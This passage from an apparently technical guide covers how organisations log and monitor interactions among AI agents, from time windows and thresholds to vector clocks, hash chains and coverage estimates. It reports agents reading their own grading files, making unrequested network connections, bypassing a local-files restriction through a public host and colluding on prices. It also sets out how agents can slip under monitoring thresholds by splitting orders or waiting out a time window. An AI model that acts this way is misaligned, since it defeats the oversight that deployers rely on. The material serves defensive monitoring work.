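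The size of the resource matters as much as the length of the window. In the overspent budget case, three agents used one spreadsheet. If the whole spreadsheet is the resource, the supplier's agent counts as close to both of the company's agents. If the resource is the cell that holds the balance, only the purchasing and budgeting agents are close. The smaller unit gives fewer false matches, but it could miss a note that one agent left in the next cell.

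The two agents took turns using the balance, at 10:00, 10:01, 10:04 and 10:05. A 30-second window would match none of these events, and a one-minute window would pair the two reads with each other and the two writes with each other. The organisation should measure the time between any two events. If it divides the day into fixed hours instead, it will not match one agent's write at 10:59 with another's read at 11:01.

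A fixed time window works poorly for written material, because a file keeps its contents long after the agent that wrote it has finished. In the AI Village, an empty file continued to mislead agents that came across it later. An analysis of the 2026 wiki incident used a 24-hour window for agents on the same page, but any fixed number is somewhat arbitrary. It is often better to start the window when an agent writes an entry and end it when someone overwrites or deletes the entry. For a limited resource, the window should last as long as the limit applies, because two orders placed six weeks apart can still overspend a quarterly budget.

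Whichever window an organisation chooses, closeness shows only that two agents had an opportunity to interact. Other evidence can help show whether they did. In *Finding Dory in the Crowd* (Katevas, Hänsel and colleagues, 2018), 24 people socialised for 45 minutes while phones and small Bluetooth beacons recorded how close they were and how they moved. A system that combined these data detected conversations with a precision of 77.8% (the share of its detections that were real) and a recall of 86.5% (the share of real conversations it detected). Its average precision, which combines results at many thresholds, was 30.2% higher than that of a method based on closeness alone.

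For software agents, the extra evidence is usually what an agent did after the contact. If an agent reads a file and then repeats an unusual name from it, or drops a plan that the file ruled out, the contact probably mattered. Proximity rules can also miss interactions, because two agents that pass information through a third agent may never use the same file or page.

### Thresholds for counting, recording and alerting

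The time window is a threshold for counting a pair of agents as interacting. An organisation may also set a threshold for recording an event and another for alerting a person to the activity of a group. Suppose that the operator of an online marketplace is worried about price collusion between sellers' agents. It could set all three thresholds like this:

| Threshold | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
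| Counting | A pair of agents | One agent read the other's price less than an hour before changing its own |
| Recording | A single event | The transaction was worth at least $1,000 |
| Alerting | A group over a period | The correlation between the sellers' price changes was above 0.8 for 30 days |

The alert is based on Chan and colleagues' example of correlated price changes, though the numbers are illustrative. Correlation measures how closely two series move together, with a maximum of 1.

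The operator can correct a bad threshold for counting or alerting by applying a new one to the same logs, but it can't recover events that fell below the recording threshold, because they were never logged. It should therefore set the recording threshold lower than it currently seems to need, and save storage by keeping less detail about small events. For example, it could record a time, a price and two identifiers instead of a full transcript.

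The thresholds also affect each other. If most sales on the marketplace are worth less than $1,000, the operator will calculate the correlation from a small and unusual part of the trade, and sellers could collude on cheap goods without raising an alert. Chan and colleagues describe diffuse impacts as hard to observe and most apparent across many cases. A threshold on the size of single events is a serious weakness for detecting these impacts because it removes the data that would reveal them.

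### False matches among many agents

A proximity rule that is rarely wrong about any one pair of agents can still produce mostly false matches. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. Suppose 100 of these pairs really interact, and the rule detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the pairs that do not interact. It flags 90 true pairs and about 4,994 false ones, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged pairs are real. An investigator checking 20 pairs a day would need about eight months to check them all.

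A rule's precision therefore depends on how common interactions are in the group used to measure it. Katevas and colleagues studied 24 people, who made only 276 possible pairs, and people told to socialise spend much of their time talking. A rule with good precision there could have very poor precision among 1,000 agents that mostly work alone.

One remedy is to flag a pair only after it has matched three times. If the matches are independent, the chance of detecting a true pair falls from 0.9 to 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the chance of flagging a false pair falls from 0.01 to 0.01³, or one in a million. On average, this leaves about 73 true pairs and 0.5 false ones.

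Matches between software agents are rarely independent, because many agents use the same popular resources every day. If 100 of the 1,000 agents open the same price list each morning, they form 4,950 pairs, nearly all of the false matches in the example. The same pairs will match again on the second and third mornings, so requiring three matches would leave about 73 true pairs among nearly 5,000 false ones, which is worse than before.

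An analyst can reduce chance matches by giving less weight to popular resources. If 10% of agents open a price list, two agents chosen at random will both open it about 1% of the time, so a match there is weak evidence of an interaction. If only two agents in 1,000 ever open a file, a match there deserves more attention. Ignoring popular resources completely would be risky, since agents could communicate through them, as they did through a package store in 2026. For these resources, the rule could require stronger evidence, such as one agent reading an entry that the other wrote.

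Requiring repeated matches also removes interactions that happen only once. The company overspent its budget in a single morning, and an agent can propose fixing prices in one message. Repetition is useful for finding lasting relations between agents, but a rule meant to catch conflicts has to detect them the first time they occur.

### Choosing and checking a threshold

An organisation can check a threshold against a labelled sample, which is a set of cases that reviewers have marked as interactions or not. The reviewers should apply the organisation's written definition and read the full logs, without knowing which cases the rule flagged. At least two reviewers should label some of the same cases. If they often disagree, the organisation should revise the definition before adjusting the threshold.

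The sample should come from ordinary operation. Katevas and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a simple proximity rule reached 90.9% precision and 92.4% recall while six people acted out conversations for four minutes. Their later system clearly outperformed a similar baseline rule in a more natural setting, so the staged test probably made the task look easier than it was.

A purely random sample doesn't work well when interactions are rare. In the example with 1,000 agents, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain 0.2 true interactions on average. The organisation should sample flagged and unflagged pairs separately and record the share of each it took, so that it can scale up the results. If reviewers labelled 500 of the 5,084 flagged pairs, they would find about nine true interactions, which is enough to show that precision is very low.

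The next step is a sensitivity check, which means moving the threshold and seeing how much the results change. Suppose that a labelled sample contains 50 true interactions, and an analyst tries four time windows on it:

| Window | Flagged | True | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 24 | 20 | 83% | 40% |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 75 | 45 | 60% | 90% |
| 24 hours | 480 | 48 | 10% | 96% |

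Lengthening the window from one minute to ten finds 20 more interactions and adds only six false matches, so there is little reason to keep the shorter window. Lengthening it from ten minutes to an hour finds five more interactions and adds 20 false matches. The hour-long window may be worth using if a missed interaction could cost the company $100,000, but not if each match takes a person half a day to investigate. The analyst should also check whether the main conclusion depends on the window. If agents seem to coordinate under a 60-minute window but not under a 50-minute one, any report of that finding should state that it depends on the window chosen.

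To find out what a recording threshold excludes, the organisation has to store a random sample of the events below it. If the marketplace has 100,000 sales a month under $1,000, it could keep a 1% sample of 1,000 sales. Finding two suspicious sales in the sample would suggest about 200 in total. If it found none, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the small sales, or 300 a month, were suspicious.

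The sample should consist of whole episodes or whole relations. If the operator gives each event a 1% chance of being kept, it will keep both halves of a given exchange only once in 10,000. It would learn more by choosing a few sellers at random and keeping all of their events.

Even a good sample of unflagged pairs can easily miss very rare interactions. In the example with 1,000 agents, the rule misses ten true pairs among more than 494,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged pairs would almost certainly contain none of the ten. Reviewers can improve their chances by also sampling pairs just outside the threshold, such as agents that used the same file 70 minutes apart when the window is an hour.

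The organisation should repeat these checks when it adds agents or changes what they do. Going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a false-match rate of 1% would produce about 20,000 false matches instead of about 5,000. Mészáros and colleagues found that no rule was best on all four collections of traffic data, which is another reason to test a threshold before copying it from one system to another.

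### Activity split to stay below a threshold

Agents can avoid a threshold by splitting their activity into smaller parts. Banks face the same problem with customers who divide a cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit. If a company records only orders of $1,000 or more, an agent could buy $6,000 of printers in seven orders of about $857, and none would appear in the log. The agent may not intend to hide anything, since it might split the order because a purchasing tool refused the full amount.

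The most direct protection against order splitting is a running total. The company could add up all orders from the same agent to the same supplier over the past 24 hours and apply the threshold to the total. The software has to hold small orders for at least that long so that it can store them all if the total passes $1,000. A second total over a longer period catches slower splitting. An agent that spends $300 a day stays under a daily threshold of $1,000 but spends $9,000 in 30 days.

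Agents can also divide the activity among themselves. If seven sub-agents each place one of the printer orders, each agent's total looks normal. The company should therefore also total orders by account, by supplier and by parent agent (the agent that started the others). Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, so a total by parent agent is only as reliable as the deployer's own record of which agent started which.

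Time windows have the same weakness, because an agent that knows the window is one hour can wait 61 minutes before reading a note. An agent can't outwait a window that lasts as long as the note exists. If a fixed window is necessary, the organisation should keep its length out of any instructions or files that the agents can read.

Splitting can leave many order amounts just below the threshold and few just above it. An analyst can look for this pattern in the random sample of small events. Ordinary prices such as $999 produce a similar cluster, so the analyst should compare the amounts with those from before the threshold took effect.

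## Writing the record: identity, content and order

Once an organisation has decided which interactions to record, it has to decide what each record contains. For the overspent budget, the most informative event is the one at 10:05, when the budgeting agent replaced the purchasing agent's $4,000 with its own $3,000. A complete record of that event could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
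| Event | budgeting-7, event 3 |
| Agent instance | budgeting-7 |
| Model and version | Name and version of the model, and version of the agent's instructions |
| Acts for | The company's finance department |
| Parent agent | None (a daily schedule started it) |
| Counterpart | purchasing-12, which wrote the value that this event replaced |
| Channel | Shared spreadsheet |
| Resource and version | "Balance" cell: last read version 41, replaced version 42, created version 43 |
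| Action and result | Write, succeeded |
| Content | $3,000 |
| Authority used | Permission to edit the budget spreadsheet |
| Time | 10:05:12 on the spreadsheet host's clock |
| Preceding event | budgeting-7, event 2 (renewed the maintenance contract) |

The version number goes up by one whenever the cell changes. Version 41 held the original $10,000, and version 42 held the $4,000 that the purchasing agent entered.

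### What the fields are for

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent. Besides the instance, the record needs to identify the model, because instances on the same model may share its faults, and the version of the instructions, because the same model can behave differently under new ones. The model that responds is not always the one the agent requested, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the two. It is part of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of software activity.

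The sender of a message names its counterpart, but no agent does this in a shared-state interaction, so the logging software has to look up who wrote the value that the agent read or replaced. The budgeting agent last read version 41 but replaced version 42, so the version numbers show that it overwrote a change it had never seen. A spreadsheet that compared the two numbers before accepting the write could have prevented the overwrite.

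The record should include the result of each attempt, because even a failed attempt can change an agent's plan, as when one agent tries to book a meeting room and finds that another has already booked it. Microsoft's *Observability* (2025), a guide to multi-agent systems, lists failures and recovery among the things to track.

The content field holds either the content itself or a hash, which is a short code computed from it. Identical texts have the same hash, and in practice different texts never do. The company could use hashes to check that the supplier received exactly the order it sent, without keeping the text. However, nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text or use the hash to find a reworded copy. Hashing also does little to keep short content secret. Anyone who knows that the balance is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10,000 can hash all 10,001 possibilities and see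 which one matches.

The authority field records the permission the agent used and any approval a person gave, because a list of the agent's permissions would show only what it could have done.

A record of the printer order would have the same fields. The counterpart would be the supplier's agent, and the resource would be the order number, which the supplier's record must also contain.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recommend that platforms log three kinds of data by default:

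- communication between agents, including prompts, responses, times and routing decisions
- actions, such as bids, prices, allocations and calls to other software
- reads and writes of shared or persistent memory

The example record has room for nearly all of this, but not for routing, the choice of which agent receives a message. If an orchestrator can send work to any of five purchasing agents, the record should identify what chose among them. An investigator looking for collusion might want to know why the same two agents kept working together.

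### Identifying the agent

An identifier can show that some agent acted, which model it ran on, or which instance it was. Suppose the company's two agents run on the same model, and the spreadsheet's history identifies only the model. If one agent enters $4,000 and the other changes it to $3,000 a minute later, the history would show one user correcting its own entry. An identifier for each instance would show that two agents made the entries.

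A name that an agent or its user chose is weak evidence of identity. OpenTelemetry's conventions define an agent's name as a readable label, such as "Math Tutor", which two applications can share, and have a separate field for a unique identifier. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an agent card in the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) as a file that identifies an agent and gives its abilities, address and login method. Its guide to version 1.0 of the protocol calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". Anyone who can publish a file can put a supplier's name in it.

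A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card, but not that the agent at that address runs the model the card describes. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers for individual instances may need cryptographic methods like those used in software attestation, which checks what software a computer is running.

A deployer can avoid most of this difficulty within its own systems. The software that starts an agent can assign the identifier and add it to every record, so the agent cannot choose or change it. For the supplier's agent, the company can record only the name the agent gave, the account it used and the key that signed its card. The record should mark these as claims by the other side.

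A sub-agent needs its own identifier, because otherwise seven sub-agents would look like one agent doing everything. It also needs its parent's identifier so that the company can total orders by parent agent.

Restarts cause a different problem. Suppose the purchasing agent crashed at 10:03, after ordering the printers, and a new instance read its notes and entered $4,000 at 10:04. The new instance's log would contain a subtraction for a purchase that instance never made. The log therefore needs an entry stating which instance the new one continues and from which event. Chan and colleagues note that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents if one agent can be seen as a continuation of another.

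An operator can also copy an agent's saved memory and start two instances from it. If both instances later quote the same confidential price, they may have taken it from the copied memory without communicating. An investigator who did not know about the copy could mistake the match for a leak between them.

Idowu and colleagues point out that no accepted rule determines when a modified agent becomes a new one. A developer whose agent has been barred from a market could slightly change the model and enter the agent again under a new name. The log can record a new identifier for every instance, along with what the instance was copied or continued from. Whoever uses the log can then decide whether two instances count as the same agent.

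Idowu and colleagues also describe platforms that give agents changing pseudonyms to prevent lasting partnerships. Such a platform needs to log each agent under a second, fixed identifier that the agents cannot see.

### Clock times and happened-before

All the times in the budget example come from one clock, on the computer that hosts the spreadsheet. Logs from different computers are harder to combine. Suppose the supplier's clock is 90 seconds slow. The purchasing agent sends the printer order at 10:02:00, and the supplier's agent receives it one second later but logs the time as 10:00:31. Anyone who sorts the two logs by time will see the supplier receive the order before the company sent it.

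Synchronising the clocks reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If every clock is within one second of the true time, two events logged less than two seconds apart could have happened in either order, and software agents can do a lot in that time.

Even perfect clocks would not show whether one event could have affected another. The budgeting agent entered its balance a minute after the purchasing agent did, but without having seen the purchasing agent's entry. Happened-before is an ordering that uses the paths along which information could travel instead of clock times. It has three rules:

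1. If one agent does two things, the earlier happened before the later.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it, and writing a value happened before reading that value.
3. If event X happened before Y, and Y happened before Z, then X happened before Z.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. They can be hours apart and still be concurrent if no information could have passed from the earlier one to the later one.

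### Vector clocks

A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each agent, that lets software compare any two events under these rules. Every agent keeps its own copy of the list, starting with zeros, and adds 1 to its own counter for each thing it does. When it sends a message, it attaches the list. The receiver keeps the larger number in each position of the two lists, then adds 1 to its own counter for the receipt.

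Take three agents, A, B and C, with their counters in that order:

| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| A writes a file | (1, 0, 0) |
| A sends a message to B | (2, 0, 0) |
| B receives the message | (2, 1, 0) |
| C writes a file | (0, 0, 1) |

For two different events e and f with clocks V(e) and V(f), the test is

$$e \text{ happened before } f \iff V_i(e) \leq V_i(f) \text{ for every agent } i$$

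A's write, (1, 0, 0), happened before B's receipt, (2, 1, 0), because none of the write's counters is larger than the receipt's. C's write, (0, 0, 1), has a larger third counter than B's receipt but smaller first and second counters, so neither event happened before the other and they are concurrent. B could not have known what C wrote, whatever times their clocks showed.

To cover shared state, the software has to store the writer's vector clock with each value and pass it to anyone who reads it. In the budget example, each company agent read the balance, bought something and wrote a new balance. Counting only these events, the purchasing agent's write has the clock (3, 0) and the budgeting agent's has (0, 3). The writes are concurrent, so the second agent changed the balance without knowing about the first agent's write.

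An unrelated message could hide this. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote its balance and then told the budgeting agent a delivery date. The message carries the clock (4, 0). The budgeting agent moves from (0, 2) to (4, 3) when it receives the message, and to (4, 4) when it writes its own balance. The purchasing agent's write, at (3, 0), now counts as happening before the budgeting agent's, even though the budgeting agent still hasn't seen the new balance. Happened-before means only that one event could have affected another. An investigator needs the version numbers in the record to find out which value the budgeting agent used.

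Vector clocks also grow with the number of agents. With 1,000 agents and four bytes per counter, each clock takes up 4 KB, and every new sub-agent adds another counter. Agents run by other companies would have to carry the clocks too.

It is often simpler to store the links and work out the order later. The example record already contains the agent's own event number, the preceding event and the version the agent last read. If messages also have identifiers, software can follow these links to reconstruct the same order. Neither method can account for an unlogged channel. If agents pass notes through one, their events will appear concurrent when they are not.

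### Traces and spans

Engineers usually follow work across several programs with traces. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. A span has a start time, an end time, some details and the identifier of its parent, the operation that called it. Together the spans form a tree. The company's two agents would produce these:

```
Run purchasing agent              Run budgeting agent
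├─ Read balance     10:00         ├─ Read balance     10:01
├─ Order printers   10:02         ├─ Renew contract   10:03
└─ Enter $4,000     10:04         └─ Enter $3,000     10:05
```

Each tree is complete, but nothing connects the two. If an orchestrator had started both agents, the trees would join at the top, but this would show only that the agents had the same parent. A call tree shows delegation well, because one agent calls another, but it can't on its own show contact through shared state, where an agent reads a file without calling the agent that wrote it.

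OpenTelemetry allows links between spans that are not parent and child, so software could link the budgeting agent's write to the purchasing agent's. But it would first have to match the two writes through the cell's version history. A trace is therefore a good place to store interaction records, but whoever sets it up still has to record resources and versions.

### OpenTelemetry and the agent protocols

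OpenTelemetry has conventions for AI agent spans, including names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. For an invocation, the only fields always required are the operation type and the model provider. The agent's identifier, name and version are required only where they apply or are available. Message content is not recorded unless the deployer turns it on. None of the required or recommended fields covers the person the agent acts for, the permission it used, or the version of a file it read, so a company that wants to record those has to add its own fields.

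The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are at the "Development" stage, so they can still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a practitioner's article in Chinese, describes the conventions for single model calls as fairly mature and those for cooperation between agents as less so. It also warns that a dashboard that filters on an old field name can silently lose data after an update. Storing the version of the conventions with each record makes such losses easier to trace.

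OpenTelemetry's overview, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, points to conventions for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, but not to any for A2A. A2A's advice to companies is that both sides of an exchange should take part in tracing and pass the trace's identifiers in a standard header of each request. Because this is only a recommendation, a supplier can follow the protocol without keeping a trace.

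A2A calls each piece of work a task. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a task carries its own identifier, an identifier for the wider conversation, its state, its history and any output. If the company and the supplier both log the task identifier, an investigator can match the two ends of the printer order. Version 1.0 of A2A also lets a client list the tasks it has permission to see in a conversation. The company could compare that list with its own records to look for orders it failed to log.

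A2A is meant to let agents exchange information without access to each other's internal state, so the company would not receive the reasoning of its supplier's agent. A third-party extension from Aion standardises how a calling A2A agent passes trace identifiers to the server, but the server should not send trace data back. The two sides are meant to compare their records in a shared logging system, which the company and its supplier would have to agree to set up.

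AGNTCY's *Observability and Evaluation* describes a more specialised option, with a data format for multi-agent systems and a software kit that can add logging to both the agents and A2A.

### Where to capture the data

An organisation can capture interactions in the software that runs the agents, at a gateway that their messages pass through, at the tools they use, or in the operating system and network underneath. Each place gives a different view:

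| Capture point | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Instructions, tool calls, sub-agents, and reasoning if the deployer keeps it | What a script does once the agent has started it |
| Message gateway | Sender, recipient, time and usually content | Messages sent another way, and contact through files |
| Tool provider | Every agent's use of that tool, in one sequence | The agents' reasons, and what they do elsewhere |
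| Operating system and network | Programs started, files opened and hosts contacted | The agents' reasons, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |

For the overspent budget, logs from the framework and the tool provider are the best combination. The framework's logs would show that both agents expected to have $10,000, and logs from the tool provider, which hosts the spreadsheet, would show the order of their reads and writes. The operating system's logs would show that both agents connected to the host, but probably not which cells they used. Network logs are more useful when agents use a channel that nobody expected.

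Each framework needs its own code to capture data. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test of whether a team of agents can do much of this programming. The agents study a framework, write the logging code and check its output against the conventions. Engineers review the plan and the code.

The other capture points need fewer changes to the agents. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes, a project for running software on many machines, sets out what traces gateways should produce. OpenTelemetry (2026) has released version 1.0 of a tool that captures traces from Linux programs without changing their source code.

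### AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records an agent from outside. The paper cites a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. A log of network connections would have shown the agents contacting the same unexpected host.

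AgentSpy runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file. In one example, an agent runs a script that is supposed to refresh some data. The agent's transcript contains one successful command, but the system calls show the script opening the user's private keys and connecting to an outside host.

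Bühler and colleagues used these records in two ways. First, they reduced each run to the commands it used, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. They gave agents 77 tasks, three times each, on three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included a run of a very different task.

In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of these, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. Eight involved network access that nobody had asked for, and in six the agent read the files used to grade it. A developer who saw only the test results would not have known about this activity.

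Bühler and colleagues' other analysis compares each system call with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys or contacting hosts not on an approved list. They ran 25 trials in which an agent's instructions directed it to a malicious script and 25 in which they did not. The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 trials. AgentSpy detected 14 of these and raised no false alarms.

In all four missed cases, the script added a malicious address to the settings that control where the agent sends its code. This changed only a file the agent was allowed to edit, and the harm would have come later, if the agent had sent code there. An interaction between agents can follow the same pattern when one agent leaves something in a permitted file and another acts on it the next day.

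Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from the monitoring tools. They ran each of 12 tasks ten times with the tools and ten times without, which was enough to detect only large effects, so a small slowdown is still possible.

AgentSpy has not been tested on interactions, since each run involved a single agent on its own machine. An analyst would have to match files and hosts across runs. The counts don't show which agent acted first, but the underlying log has a time for each call it records. The log leaves out most operations on a file already open. If an agent opened a shared file at 10:00 and read it again at 10:30 without reopening it, the log would include only the 10:00 access. The analyst would know that two agents had used the file, but might not know whether one had read the other's change.

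### Storage

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each taking 2,000 steps a day, and stores 8 KB for each step. That makes 16 GB a day, or about 5.8 TB a year. If it instead stores the agent's whole context (everything the model receives as input) at every step, and this averages 200 KB, the total rises to 400 GB a day, or 146 TB a year. Most of this is repetition, because each call to the model includes the earlier messages again.

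The company can store each piece of content once and refer to it by its hash. If 8 KB of the context is new at each step, the content takes up 16 GB a day again. A 200 KB context made of 8 KB pieces needs 25 references, which at 32 bytes each add 1.6 GB a day across all the agents. Nothing is lost as long as the pieces survive, but one damaged piece affects every record that refers to it. Software also has to reassemble a context before anyone can read it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a set of course notes, similarly recommends storing the content separately and keeping only references in the trace.

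Sampling saves more space but loses whole events. A random sample of single runs would rarely include both sides of a contact, so the company should choose a few groups of runs that share a task or a resource and keep everything from them, as with the marketplace's small sales.

Summaries keep some information about every step. At half a kilobyte per step, they would take up 1 GB a day. But they lose the exact wording, which an investigator sometimes needs. A summary stating that eight coding agents "discussed the calculation" would hide that they never agreed on a rounding convention. If a language model writes the summaries, it may also leave out a detail that later matters.

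The interaction records are small. If one step in 20 is an interaction and its record takes 1 KB, the company's 1,000 agents produce 100 MB of records a day, less than 1% of the 16 GB. It therefore makes sense to keep all of them and save space on the rest of the log.

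## Keeping the record complete, trustworthy and lawful

A company can design its interaction records well and still end up with a misleading log. An interaction may never reach the log, a record may be false when the software writes it, or somebody may change a true record later. Each failure needs a different safeguard:

| Failure | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction never recorded | The budgeting agent renews the contract through a script that no logging software covers | A second, independent log of the same interactions |
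| Record false when written | The supplier's slow clock gives the printer order the wrong time | Comparison with the other side's record of the same event |
| Record changed later | An employee changes the contract's price from $7,000 to $1,000 | A hash chain whose latest value somebody else holds |

Numbering each agent's events consecutively makes some omissions detectable. If the log contains events 1, 2 and 4 from one agent, event 3 is missing. An event that never received a number leaves no gap, so this check can't detect it.

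Records can be wrong by accident, as when an entry has the wrong time, or falsified on purpose. Investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to deal with falsified entries. An agent that can edit its own log can falsify it, so the software that runs the agent should write the records and deny the agent permission to change them.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the hash before it as well as on the record's own content:

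$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here H is the hash function, r_i is record number i, and h_i is the hash stored with it. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0, such as zero. Three records from the budget example would give this chain:

| Record | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| r_1 | The purchasing agent orders printers for $6,000 | h_1 = H(h_0, r_1) |
| r_2 | The budgeting agent renews a contract for $7,000 | h_2 = H(h_1, r_2) |
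| r_3 | The purchasing agent enters a balance of $4,000 | h_3 = H(h_2, r_3) |

To check the log, an auditor starts from h_0, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. If an employee has changed the price in r_2 to $1,000, the auditor's result for r_2 won't match h_2. The employee could replace h_2 with the new result, but then the auditor's result for r_3 wouldn't match h_3. If the employee replaces h_3 as well, every hash matches and the auditor doesn't detect the change.

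The company therefore has to give the latest hash to somebody outside its control. If the auditor received h_3 before the employee changed anything, the last hash in the altered log will differ from the auditor's copy. In practice, the employee can't find different records that produce the original h_3. The comparison also detects deleted or reordered records. h_3 alone shows only that something changed, but if the auditor also has copies of h_1 and h_2, they can see that the first difference is at r_2.

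Each hash held outside the company protects only the records made before it was sent. If the company sends a hash every midnight, an employee can rewrite the morning's records at noon without being detected. A dishonest company could also keep two versions of its log and send a different hash to each of two outsiders, who would notice only if they compared hashes.

A hash chain protects whatever the software put into it. If the supplier's clock was slow, the chain preserves the wrong time. If the contract renewal never reached the log, the remaining records still form a valid chain.

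Material that agents read can change too. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let people edit any existing post without proving who they were, so a post could change after somebody had checked it. A record that only links to such a post could mislead an investigator, so records should also include a copy or hash of the text the agent read.

### Estimating coverage

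Coverage is the share of actual interactions that appear in the records. Nobody can count the missing interactions directly, but an investigator can estimate their number by comparing two independent logs. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose that a deployer's log contains 900 interactions through a certain tool, the tool provider's log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The provider recorded 720 of the deployer's 900, or 80%. If it also recorded 80% of all the interactions, then its 800 are 80% of the total:

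$$N = \frac{900 \times 800}{720} = 1{,}000$$

| | In the provider's log | Not in the provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the deployer's log | 720 | 180 |
| Not in the deployer's log | 80 | About 20 (estimated) |

The deployer's log has an estimated coverage of 90%, the provider's 80%, and the two together 98%. By the usual formula, sampling error would move the estimated total by only about 10 in either direction.

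A much larger error can come from assuming the logs are independent. Suppose another 200 interactions went through a script that neither log covers. The three counts and the estimate of 1,000 would stay the same, but the true total would be 1,200. The combined coverage would be about 82% instead of 98%.

The estimate is also too low if some interactions are harder for both logs to capture. Suppose there are 500 ordinary interactions, of which each log captures 90%, and 500 through scripts, of which each captures 30%. Each log then contains 600 interactions, with 450 in both, which gives an estimate of 800 instead of 1,000. If an analyst can tell the two kinds apart, estimating them separately gives the correct total of 500 each. Separate estimates still miss interactions that neither log could capture.

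Poor matching causes the opposite error. If missing order numbers kept an analyst from matching 72 of the 720 shared interactions, the estimate would rise to about 1,111. The analyst should also exclude interactions that only one log could have contained, such as the deployer's records of a different tool.

A company can check the estimate by planting test interactions. If it has two test agents exchange 100 notes through a shared folder and finds 70 in the log, coverage of that kind of exchange is about 70%. The test can't measure coverage of a channel that nobody thought to include.

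### Records held by different organisations

In a marketplace, each seller can see its own agent's prices and reasoning, but no seller sees whether all the agents are raising prices together. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap. For marketplaces and other settings where organisations have agreed on common rules, they propose several controls:

- a shared identity system that links each agent to an organisation or person that others can verify
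- a shared log that reveals later changes
- a signature from each organisation on the records of its own agents' actions
- monitoring that combines data from all participants to look for patterns across the whole group

For the printer order, the company would sign a record that its purchasing agent ordered $6,000 of printers, and the supplier would sign a record of the order it received. If the supplier's record showed $8,000, an investigator would know that the two sides disagreed and that neither could deny its own statement. The signatures would not show which amount was correct. Reid and colleagues point out more generally that a signature commits an organisation to a record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened.

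Reid and colleagues would require participants to share monitoring data, partly because a seller whose agent colludes can profit from the collusion and has little reason to report it. This is probably the strongest argument for a compulsory system, since the sellers with the most to hide would be the least likely to join a voluntary one.

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. A seller's log may reveal its costs, customers and pricing strategy, and sellers who could read each other's logs would find it easier to collude. It would be safer for the marketplace to collect the logs and keep each seller's data from its competitors. For some purposes, participants could use what Reid and colleagues call selective disclosure, where an agent proves a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing its account balance. This would help a supplier decide whether to accept an order, but an analyst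 looking for price collusion would still need the prices.

Cost is another obstacle. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor their riskiest uses of agents most closely. They cite Anthropic's filters for harmful model output, which at first added about 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a check that needs little computation on everything, and a more intensive check only on what the first one flagged. Monitoring across organisations could work similarly, with participants sharing a few numbers from every transaction and providing fuller records only when those numbers look suspicious. But the first check would have to cover the whole group, because each seller's prices could look normal on their own.

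Incompatible formats make the logs hard to join. Reid and colleagues warn that vendors such as Microsoft, AWS and Google may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting their identity systems. A common format may not be enough, because one company might use a field called "authorised" for an order that a manager approved, and another for an order within the agent's spending limit. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format to record the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. For interaction records, it would also need to identify the other agent.

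These controls are even harder to apply on the open internet, where no marketplace operator mediates between agents. Reid and colleagues report that no infrastructure yet exists there for monitoring whole populations of agents. Even counting the participants is difficult. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people.

### When only the final text survives

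Text often leaves the system that produced it, for example when somebody copies a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover which agent wrote each part without a log.

The method puts a hidden statistical pattern into the text as the agents write it. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) according to a set of probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, depending on the tokens before them. An auditor who holds all the keys later moves a window along the text and scores each agent:

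$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

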